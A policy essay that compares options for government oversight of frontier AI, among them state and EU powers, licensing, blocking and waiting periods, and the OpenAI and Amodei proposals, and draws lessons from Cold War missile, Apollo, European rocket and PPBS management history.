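Neither California nor New York can reject a model because its safety framework is weak. The fines are also small. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Bad publicity may worry a large laboratory more than either fine.

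A company can also write one document for the state and work from another. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic produced a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. An official would need to see how staff make decisions to know which document they follow.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives regulators much more authority over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents and run its own tests on a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the European market or order a recall. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company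 with a turnover of $33 billion, the maximum would be about $1 billion.

This comes closer to the Air Force's right to reject a missile, and the fines are large enough to matter. But the act does not require the Commission to approve a model before its release. If the Commission acts only after a model is on sale, people may already have misused it.

The Commission's strongest sanction is exclusion from the European market. An American laboratory could keep a disputed model out of Europe and still sell it elsewhere or use it to develop the next one. Europeans would lose access to the model, but an attack carried out with it could still reach them. The threat of exclusion works best on a company that earns much of its income in Europe.

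### Licensing

An AI licence, like the one a nuclear plant needs, could cover training and internal use as well as sales. Officials could then act before an accident inside a laboratory.

Several American proposals would instead let the government block a model. Before the November election, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government stop unsafe releases and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow the secretary of homeland security to order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI product. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could also inspect laboratories and order a pause.

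A licensing requirement and a power to block have different effects when the agency is short of staff. Suppose the agency can examine ten models a year and companies want to release thirty. Under a licensing system, the other twenty must wait, whereas if the agency has only a power to block, companies can release them unexamined.

Licensing AI would also be harder than licensing reactors because there is no accepted standard for a safe frontier model. A nuclear inspector can compare a pipe's thickness with the design, whereas an AI examiner can find that a model fails a test but cannot yet say which tests it would have to pass to count as safe. An early licensing law would therefore leave the agency wide discretion, so companies would need a way to appeal its decisions.

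### A government-run project

A government could recover nearly all the buyer's powers by developing frontier AI itself, or by hiring the laboratories to do it, as the Atomic Energy Commission hired General Electric to run Hanford. The government would set the goals, own the models and decide whether a training run went ahead.

The cost would be enormous. In 1958, Schriever's missiles cost over $1 billion a year, perhaps $11 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, although such commitments are spread over years. The government would also have to attract the experts or take over the companies that employ them.

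Government ownership would not guarantee caution. A government AI project would have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission, and it would give the president direct control over very powerful models. The administration's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government owner might remove limits that a private company had kept. Laboratories in other countries would also go on developing AI outside the project unless those countries stopped as well.

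A smaller public project could make sense. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends building computing capacity that the government could use to evaluate and run frontier models. Officials would then depend less on the laboratories for testing equipment, but they would still need a law to get access to unreleased models.

### The OpenAI and Amodei proposals

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary early access. On 30 November, Amodei outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposal's main provisions.

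| | OpenAI's blueprint | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | CAISI tests the most capable models before public release | Government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models |
| Power to stop a model | None | Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Scrutiny inside the company | Annual audits and periodic visits by certified assessors | Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's |
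| Using AI to build better AI | Companies measure progress and share the results | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| State laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them | States may set stricter rules |

#### Testing without a veto

Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would first give CAISI money, staff and a permanent legal basis. Testing would become mandatory only once CAISI could handle the work. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the company would publish the findings and explain its response, but the company would still decide whether to release the model. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that lacked a recognised evaluation.

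The plan also sets a deadline. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from endless delays, but it would also let Congress weaken the system by underfunding CAISI. A better rule might allow a short extension when testers have found a specific danger and need to finish investigating it.

OpenAI would benefit if one federal law replaced the state laws on these risks. A single set of rules would be easier to follow, but it would also stop states from filling gaps that Congress left. Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

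#### Blocking and waiting

Amodei's plan would require companies to assess a frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. An agency would set thresholds for dangerous abilities and could block models that crossed them unless their safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power but gives no numbers for the thresholds, so it is hard to judge how strict the plan would be.

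The waiting period concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Suppose a laboratory finishes a much stronger model on 1 March. With a 90-day wait, the laboratory could not use it to develop the next frontier model until 30 May, except for safety work. Evaluators would have time to look for faults before the model writes code for its successor. The agency could extend the wait.

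The law would have to define "much stronger". Otherwise a company could release a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger a waiting period. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a weaker version. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. This is a good objection to relying on the company's promise, and it also supports putting evaluators inside the laboratories, where they could check the schedule and the research.

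Those evaluators may see less than the plan suggests. Mowshowitz, who supports much of Amodei's plan, says laboratories have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would achieve much if a company treated them as paperwork. Air Force officers had a similar problem at Convair, but they could threaten to withhold money, whereas AI evaluators would need a regulator to back them up.

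#### The chances in Congress

Others want stronger measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

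Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has worked on a draft bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. She also wants rules on when AI companies are liable for harm.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they do not have enough votes to act alone. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract that much support, but stronger rules probably would not.

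### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. In August 2026 he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line while China moved ahead.

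In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they thought their models were dangerous. In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies lead the field and need nobody's permission to slow down. He accused them of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. He also said that METR, which evaluates AI models, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

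In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. He mainly replies that voluntary restraint by some companies is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Google's models are also among the strongest, so an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would not cover all the leading models.

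The charge about liability does not fit the published plans. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they follow the new rules, and OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" in its blueprint. Amodei would also exempt smaller companies from the rules. A waiting period would hurt the leading laboratory most, since its rivals could catch up while it waited.

Sacks is more convincing about delay and independence. An AI agency could fall behind on its work, as the nuclear regulators did. A new company reaching the frontier would have to meet standards that its established rivals helped write. The common fund suggested for auditors could also pay the evaluators, and the agency could publish its reasons for each decision.

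In November Sacks added that an approval agency might use its power to censor ideas it disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the fear of abuse more plausible, but it does not show that the lack of a licensing law prevents abuse. Officials took two models offline in June with an unpublished order, and Sacks defended the administration the next day. A law that listed the dangers officials could consider, required written reasons and gave companies a quick court appeal would make that kind of decision harder.

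## Checking whether the institution works and whether its methods carry over

An AI agency could have a good law, expert staff and the power to block a model, and still do its job badly. Its reports might not reveal this, just as the Air Force's did not in 1960. Colonel Ray Soper, a deputy of Schriever's, put the missiles' reliability at 56 per cent. According to Johnson, he called the figure of nearly 80 per cent that Congress had received "optimistically inaccurate".

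The difference would have mattered a great deal in a war. Suppose a commander wants a 95 per cent chance that at least one missile works. Two missiles are enough if each works 80 per cent of the time. If each works 56 per cent of the time, the commander needs four, even assuming they fail independently.

When the Strategic Air Command reported a "zero probability" of hitting a target that October, it was measuring whether it could launch an Atlas and hit anything with it, which was not what the missile office's estimate measured. The missile office had as much of a stake in the answer as the command did, because it needed money from Congress. An outsider could not have found the truth by picking a figure between the two estimates.

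Four reviews followed:

- **November 1960:** A board from three Air Force commands recommended more tests and better procedures, under the name "Golden Ram".
- **December 1960:** After a Titan exploded, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates ordered an investigation by the Weapon Systems Evaluation Group, which analysed weapons for his office.
- **Spring 1961:** A Senate subcommittee held its hearings on the missile failures.
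- **May 1961:** The Defense Department's director of research and engineering finished another study, which criticised the rushed tests.

Outsiders had to judge the missile office's schedules because the office could not do so independently. The reviewers probably used much of the same test data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate sets of tests would have been. The reviews were also not the only cause of the improvements that followed, since the Air Force had begun configuration control on Minuteman a year before the first review. Pressure from Congress did, however, give it a strong reason to extend such methods.

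### From Minuteman to Apollo

One way to test a method is to try it somewhere else. NASA had trouble controlling the cost of its early space programmes. Landis reports in *50 years after the Eagle landed* that the contract for the Mercury capsule grew from about $19 million to $143 million, and that the cost of the next programme, Gemini, more than doubled in two years.

NASA's administrator, James Webb, hired George Mueller from Space Technology Laboratories to run human spaceflight. Mueller asked for Samuel Phillips, who had kept Minuteman on schedule. Phillips arrived in early 1964 and soon asked Schriever for more Air Force officers to fill 55 positions, mostly in project control and configuration management. NASA therefore brought in experienced people along with the method.

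NASA's engineers resisted configuration management because it required them to settle Apollo's requirements and specifications. Even Wernher von Braun, who led the development of Apollo's rockets, asked for "a little more flexibility", according to Lichtgarn's review of *The Secret of Apollo*. NASA (2013) credits the Air Force officers with spreading the reforms through its human spaceflight office.

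Phillips also sent a team of nearly 100 experts to examine North American Aviation, which built several parts of Apollo. Their report criticised almost every aspect of the company's management. The company's performance improved, but in January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. Investigators blamed faulty wiring, a capsule the crew could not leave quickly, and a failure to appreciate the danger of filling it with pure oxygen.

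Landis writes that Congress found no fault with Phillips's management system. That may be right, but it also indicates a limit of the system, since a change board can approve a dangerous design and record it perfectly. Somebody still has to look for the hazards, which is why NASA borrowed system safety from the military after the fire.

Astronauts landed on the moon in July 1969, before the deadline. Apollo is good evidence that configuration management could move between two government programmes that built similar machines with similar contractors. But NASA also had excellent engineers, a presidential goal and $25.4 billion, so it is hard to tell from Apollo's success how much the method contributed.

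The method also needed upkeep. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA asked Phillips to review its management, and he found that the discipline he had introduced had eroded, though he was not a neutral judge of his own system. Still, an overseer who had confirmed that an AI laboratory had a change board would need to return and check whether the board still rejected any proposed changes.

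### The European comparison

In July 1969, the month of the moon landing, a European rocket failed for the fourth time in a row. Seven countries had formed the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build it. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and Germany the third, while Italy built a test satellite. Each government hired and supervised its own companies, and ELDO's central staff could not award the contracts or direct the engineering.

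Johnson argues in *The Secret of Apollo* that ELDO failed because it lacked systems management, the combination of planning, testing and change control that the Americans had developed. Every flight that involved more than one stage failed, and all but one of these failures arose where the parts met. When the Germans and Italians first tried to join their sections, the connecting rings had different diameters.

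The last rocket exploded about two and a half minutes after take-off in November 1971. According to Badenoch's *Europe goes up with a bang*, the inquiry found that the British company Marconi had supplied guidance and control units without further explanation, and that the German team that installed them did not know how they worked.

A second organisation, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), built scientific satellites, borrowed heavily from NASA's methods, and did much better. The European Space Agency (ESA), which replaced both bodies in 1975, kept those methods and later built a successful rocket, Ariane.

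ELDO and ESRO differed in more than their management, so comparing them falls short of an experiment, even though many of the same governments belonged to both in the same years. Krige points out in an essay in *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994) that the British stage had been in development since the mid-1950s and flew well in 1964, whereas Germany had to start almost from nothing in 1961. Rockets also had military uses, so governments wanted to control how much their partners learned. Scientific satellites were less sensitive, and ESRO could launch them on American rockets.

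ELDO's management was therefore weak partly because its members were secretive. Copying NASA's procedures would not have given ELDO's central staff the authority to use them. Krige also thinks "failure" is too simple a word, because France learned from ELDO how not to run a large project and used expertise from the programme to build Ariane. *Europa 2*, a history by the French space agency CNES, also credits the failed rockets with laying the foundations for Ariane.

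ESA's methods did not prevent every failure in how parts worked together. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 was lost because it carried a guidance system from Ariane 4 that nobody had tested for the new rocket's launch conditions. Furniss reports that the inquiry recommended better tests and changes in project management.

The European record supports giving someone authority over the whole product, including access to what each contributor knows. This would be hard to arrange for AI. A hospital might connect one company's model to another company's software, and each company might refuse to show the other how its part works.

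### A method that did not travel well

Systems analysis went from RAND to the Pentagon after Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961. It then went to the civilian agencies as the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS). Analysts using PPBS were supposed to:

1. State what the government was trying to achieve.
2. Group together all the spending that served that purpose, whichever office spent it.
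3. List different ways of achieving the purpose.
4. Estimate the costs and effects of each over several years.
5. Use the comparison to write the budget.

A traditional budget lists what the government pays for, such as salaries and contracts. PPBS organised the budget by what the money was meant to produce. Pentagon analysts, for example, could compare the Air Force's bombers and Minuteman missiles with the Navy's Polaris missiles, because all three could destroy the same targets.

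Suppose a civilian agency wants to prevent road deaths. A seat belt campaign would cost $2 million and prevent 100 deaths, or $20,000 per death prevented. A driver training scheme would cost $10 million and prevent 125, or $80,000 per death prevented. If the agency can choose only one, the training scheme would prevent 25 more deaths for an extra $8 million, or $320,000 per additional death prevented. This comparison is useful, but the president cannot use the same arithmetic to decide whether to spend the $8 million on teaching children to read instead.

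President Lyndon Johnson ordered the civilian agencies to adopt PPBS in 1965. Its supporters hoped it would bring order to scattered programmes. The Public Interest's *Editors' Note* (1967) gives the example of education, which 40 agencies handled. Gorham's *PPBS* (1967) described people who imagined that "cost-benefiters" with computers were taking over the government's decisions. In 1971 the Nixon administration stopped requiring agencies to submit the analyses with their budgets.

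People have explained the failure in several ways:

- **Too much to know.** Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020) argues that nobody can trace causes and consequences across every important area of policy.
- **Politics.** Harlow (1973), in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of PPBS*, blames its supporters' naive view of how political decisions happen.
- **Unused information.** Allen Schick, a budget scholar quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Information is not transformation* (2019), observed that governments often push aside evidence about results when they divide up money.
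- **Ineptitude.** Havens (1977), in *Looking Back at PPBS*, mentions that some people attributed its death to this.

The political explanation has the best support. Harlow notes that early critics had predicted the failure for these reasons, and a prediction is more convincing than an explanation devised afterwards. Schick's observation also fits the political explanation well. Ineptitude is less likely to be the main cause because, according to *Program Budgeting and the Performance Movement*, a few agencies revived the method decades later and met the same limits.

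The claim about knowledge is plausible for the government as a whole but too strong for smaller decisions. The Pentagon kept its version of PPBS for decades, though this does not prove the system improved its choices. McNamara could compare weapons with similar purposes and had authority over all the services, advantages that the heads of civilian agencies often lacked.

Harlow thought the productive parts of PPBS could work without the whole system. An AI agency could likewise compare two safeguards against the same kind of cyberattack without first ranking every danger from AI.

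### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

Some sociologists doubt that any management method can make certain technologies safe. Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the Three Mile Island accident. The theory holds that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, so that failures interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before people can respond. Such systems need central control to deal with fast-moving failures, but they also need people on the spot who understand the system to make decisions when something unexpected happens, and an organisation can't fully provide both.

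*Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, describes a false alarm in 1979. American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after training data entered the system at the same time as a brief circuit failure at a ground station. The United States began preparing to retaliate before people realised the mistake.

Supporters of high reliability theory reply that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They study groups such as the crews of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, and Naval Reactors' record supports their argument. These organisations listen to experienced operators regardless of rank, learn from small failures, and let people on the spot depart from procedure when necessary.

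Neither normal accident theory nor high reliability theory is easy to disprove. Supporters of the first can attribute a system's 30 years of safe operation to luck, and supporters of the second can say that a respected organisation that has an accident was not reliable after all. Many high reliability studies also looked at operations that protected safety from competing goals, which an AI laboratory racing its rivals may not do.

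#### The software was already faulty

Both theories are mostly about how people operate a system once they have it. *Machine Failing* argues that many military accidents begin years earlier, when contractors write software with little advice from the people who will use it. By the time those people test it, the basic design is too expensive to change.

In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it climbing. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, a combat veteran and engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The ship had no such display, so the crew had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. The 153-page official report did not mention RCA.

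The Patriot air defence system had similar problems. In 1991 it failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but nobody treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. In 2003, three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in Iraq involved friendly aircraft. The system had already had trouble telling friend from enemy in training.

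These cases count against normal accident theory as a complete explanation, because people knew about several of the faults and could have repaired them. One of the 2003 accidents fits the theory better, because Patriot radars working close together produced false missile tracks, which would have been hard to predict.

The study covers only four American cases, three of them chosen because accidents happened, so it cannot show how often the same way of buying software produced safe systems. But the fourth case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, suggests that software teams can reduce risks by working with users and revising the software as they go.

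An AI overseer can draw on both theories. It can press laboratories to repair known faults quickly and to consult a model's future users before settling its design. It can also try to loosen the coupling, for example by limiting how much an AI agent can do before a person checks its work.

### Successes, rivals and money

The best-known cases in this history are mostly successes. Polaris and Minuteman entered service, Naval Reactors kept its reactors safe, and Apollo reached the moon. When most of the cases studied are successes, a method they used can look effective even if it did nothing.

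Suppose 50 programmes use a review board and 50 do not, and ten in each group succeed, so the boards make no difference. A historian who studies only the ten successful programmes with boards may well hear their managers give the boards some of the credit. The historian would also need to find the 40 programmes that had boards and failed.

Failures of this kind are common. According to Bernstein, most attempts to improve federal management since 1921 failed or fell short. The cases of ELDO, PPBS and the Atomic Energy Commission are useful partly because they correct the impression that famous methods usually work.

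The successes also shared unusual conditions. Schriever, Rickover and the managers of Polaris and Apollo could all point to the Soviet Union when they needed money or wanted to overrule an opponent. An AI regulator may have plenty of money if Congress is frightened, but fear of Chinese competition is often a reason to give it less power.

Some comparisons, such as comparing liquid-fuelled missiles before and after the new engineering methods were introduced, avoid part of the selection problem. But the record provides better evidence that an arrangement can work than of how often it will.

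### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Researchers who draw on nuclear history for AI face the same difficulty. The 43 works that Hatz reviewed fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival countries, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The last group is fairly new and the most closely related to oversight institutions. Several of its authors recommend a single outside body with deep technical expertise that monitors development as well as use.

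Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic. That may partly reflect the review's selection criteria. Each work had to use nuclear history explicitly and make recommendations for AI, so a researcher who looked at nuclear regulation and found nothing useful was less likely to be included. The review collects proposals but does not test whether they work. Hatz also warns that nuclear history is a single case and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

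Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between the two technologies matter more than the similarities. Their main objections are:

- A country can run many nuclear power plants without making the material for a bomb. No such line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a model that helps design drugs might also help make a nerve agent.
- Inspectors can often see reactors and fuel being moved. Once a company releases a model openly, people can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards.
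- Governments controlled the early bombs. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two.
- The world agreed on nuclear controls after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but AI has not caused deaths on that scale.

They do see one important similarity, which is that both technologies need scarce physical inputs. Advanced AI requires specialised chips, and a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium.

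These objections are strong against a plan to stop AI from spreading the way treaties limited nuclear weapons, but weaker against learning from how governments inspected shipyards or licensed nuclear power plants. Private companies owned the plants, and the rule that an inspector should not depend on a plant's owner isn't specific to nuclear technology. But the first objection still makes licensing AI difficult, because a reactor has one main purpose and an AI model has thousands.

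Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from other fields too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how to operate their ships near one another without limiting the ships themselves, and a similar agreement could require countries to report dangerous AI incidents. The choice of analogy should depend on the problem. The history of missiles is useful for managing rapid design changes, while the history of reactors is useful for keeping a regulator independent.

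### Signs that an AI overseer is working

Methods that worked for earlier technologies may not work for AI, so an AI oversight body should collect evidence about its own performance from the start. The number of reports it publishes would be a poor measure. PPBS produced a great deal of analysis that did not determine budgets, and the Navy's PERT charts did more to impress visitors than to guide engineers.

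Four better signs would be:

| Sign | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found before release | Compare the serious flaws the overseer found with those that others found later | A low number could mean a safe model or weak tests |
| Decisions changed | Record the company's plans before the review and compare them with what it does | A company could leave out a safeguard so that it can "agree" to add it |
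| Time from finding to repair | Count the days until someone confirms that the repair works | Easy repairs could hide serious flaws that stay open |
| Accuracy of company reports | Repeat some of the company's measurements | The two sides may be counting different things |

The first sign is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Two teams searching separately can help estimate the total. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it may have found about half of all the flaws, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, which would leave about five undiscovered.

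The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all the flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the true total will be higher than the estimate. The overseer could hire teams with different methods, or secretly plant a few known flaws in a test version of a model and see whether the teams find them.

Average repair times can also mislead, because they leave out flaws that are still open. If a laboratory fixes eight flaws in two weeks each and leaves two open for a year, its average is still two weeks. The overseer should report open flaws separately, with the most dangerous first. A repair should count as finished only when it is in use, so the Patriot's software fix would not have counted until it was running on the computers in Saudi Arabia.

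An overseer could game any of these measures. Ramo-Wooldridge kept records of the contractors' errors partly to prove its own value, and an AI overseer might demand trivial changes to show that it influences decisions. An outside body such as GAO could examine a random sample of cases each year, including releases that the overseer approved without changes.

Outsiders can make only a rough start on this for existing AI bodies. Companies credit the British institute with finding vulnerabilities, which is evidence of the first sign. But they have not published a complete list of what it found, what they changed as a result or how long the repairs took. CAISI's work is even harder to judge.
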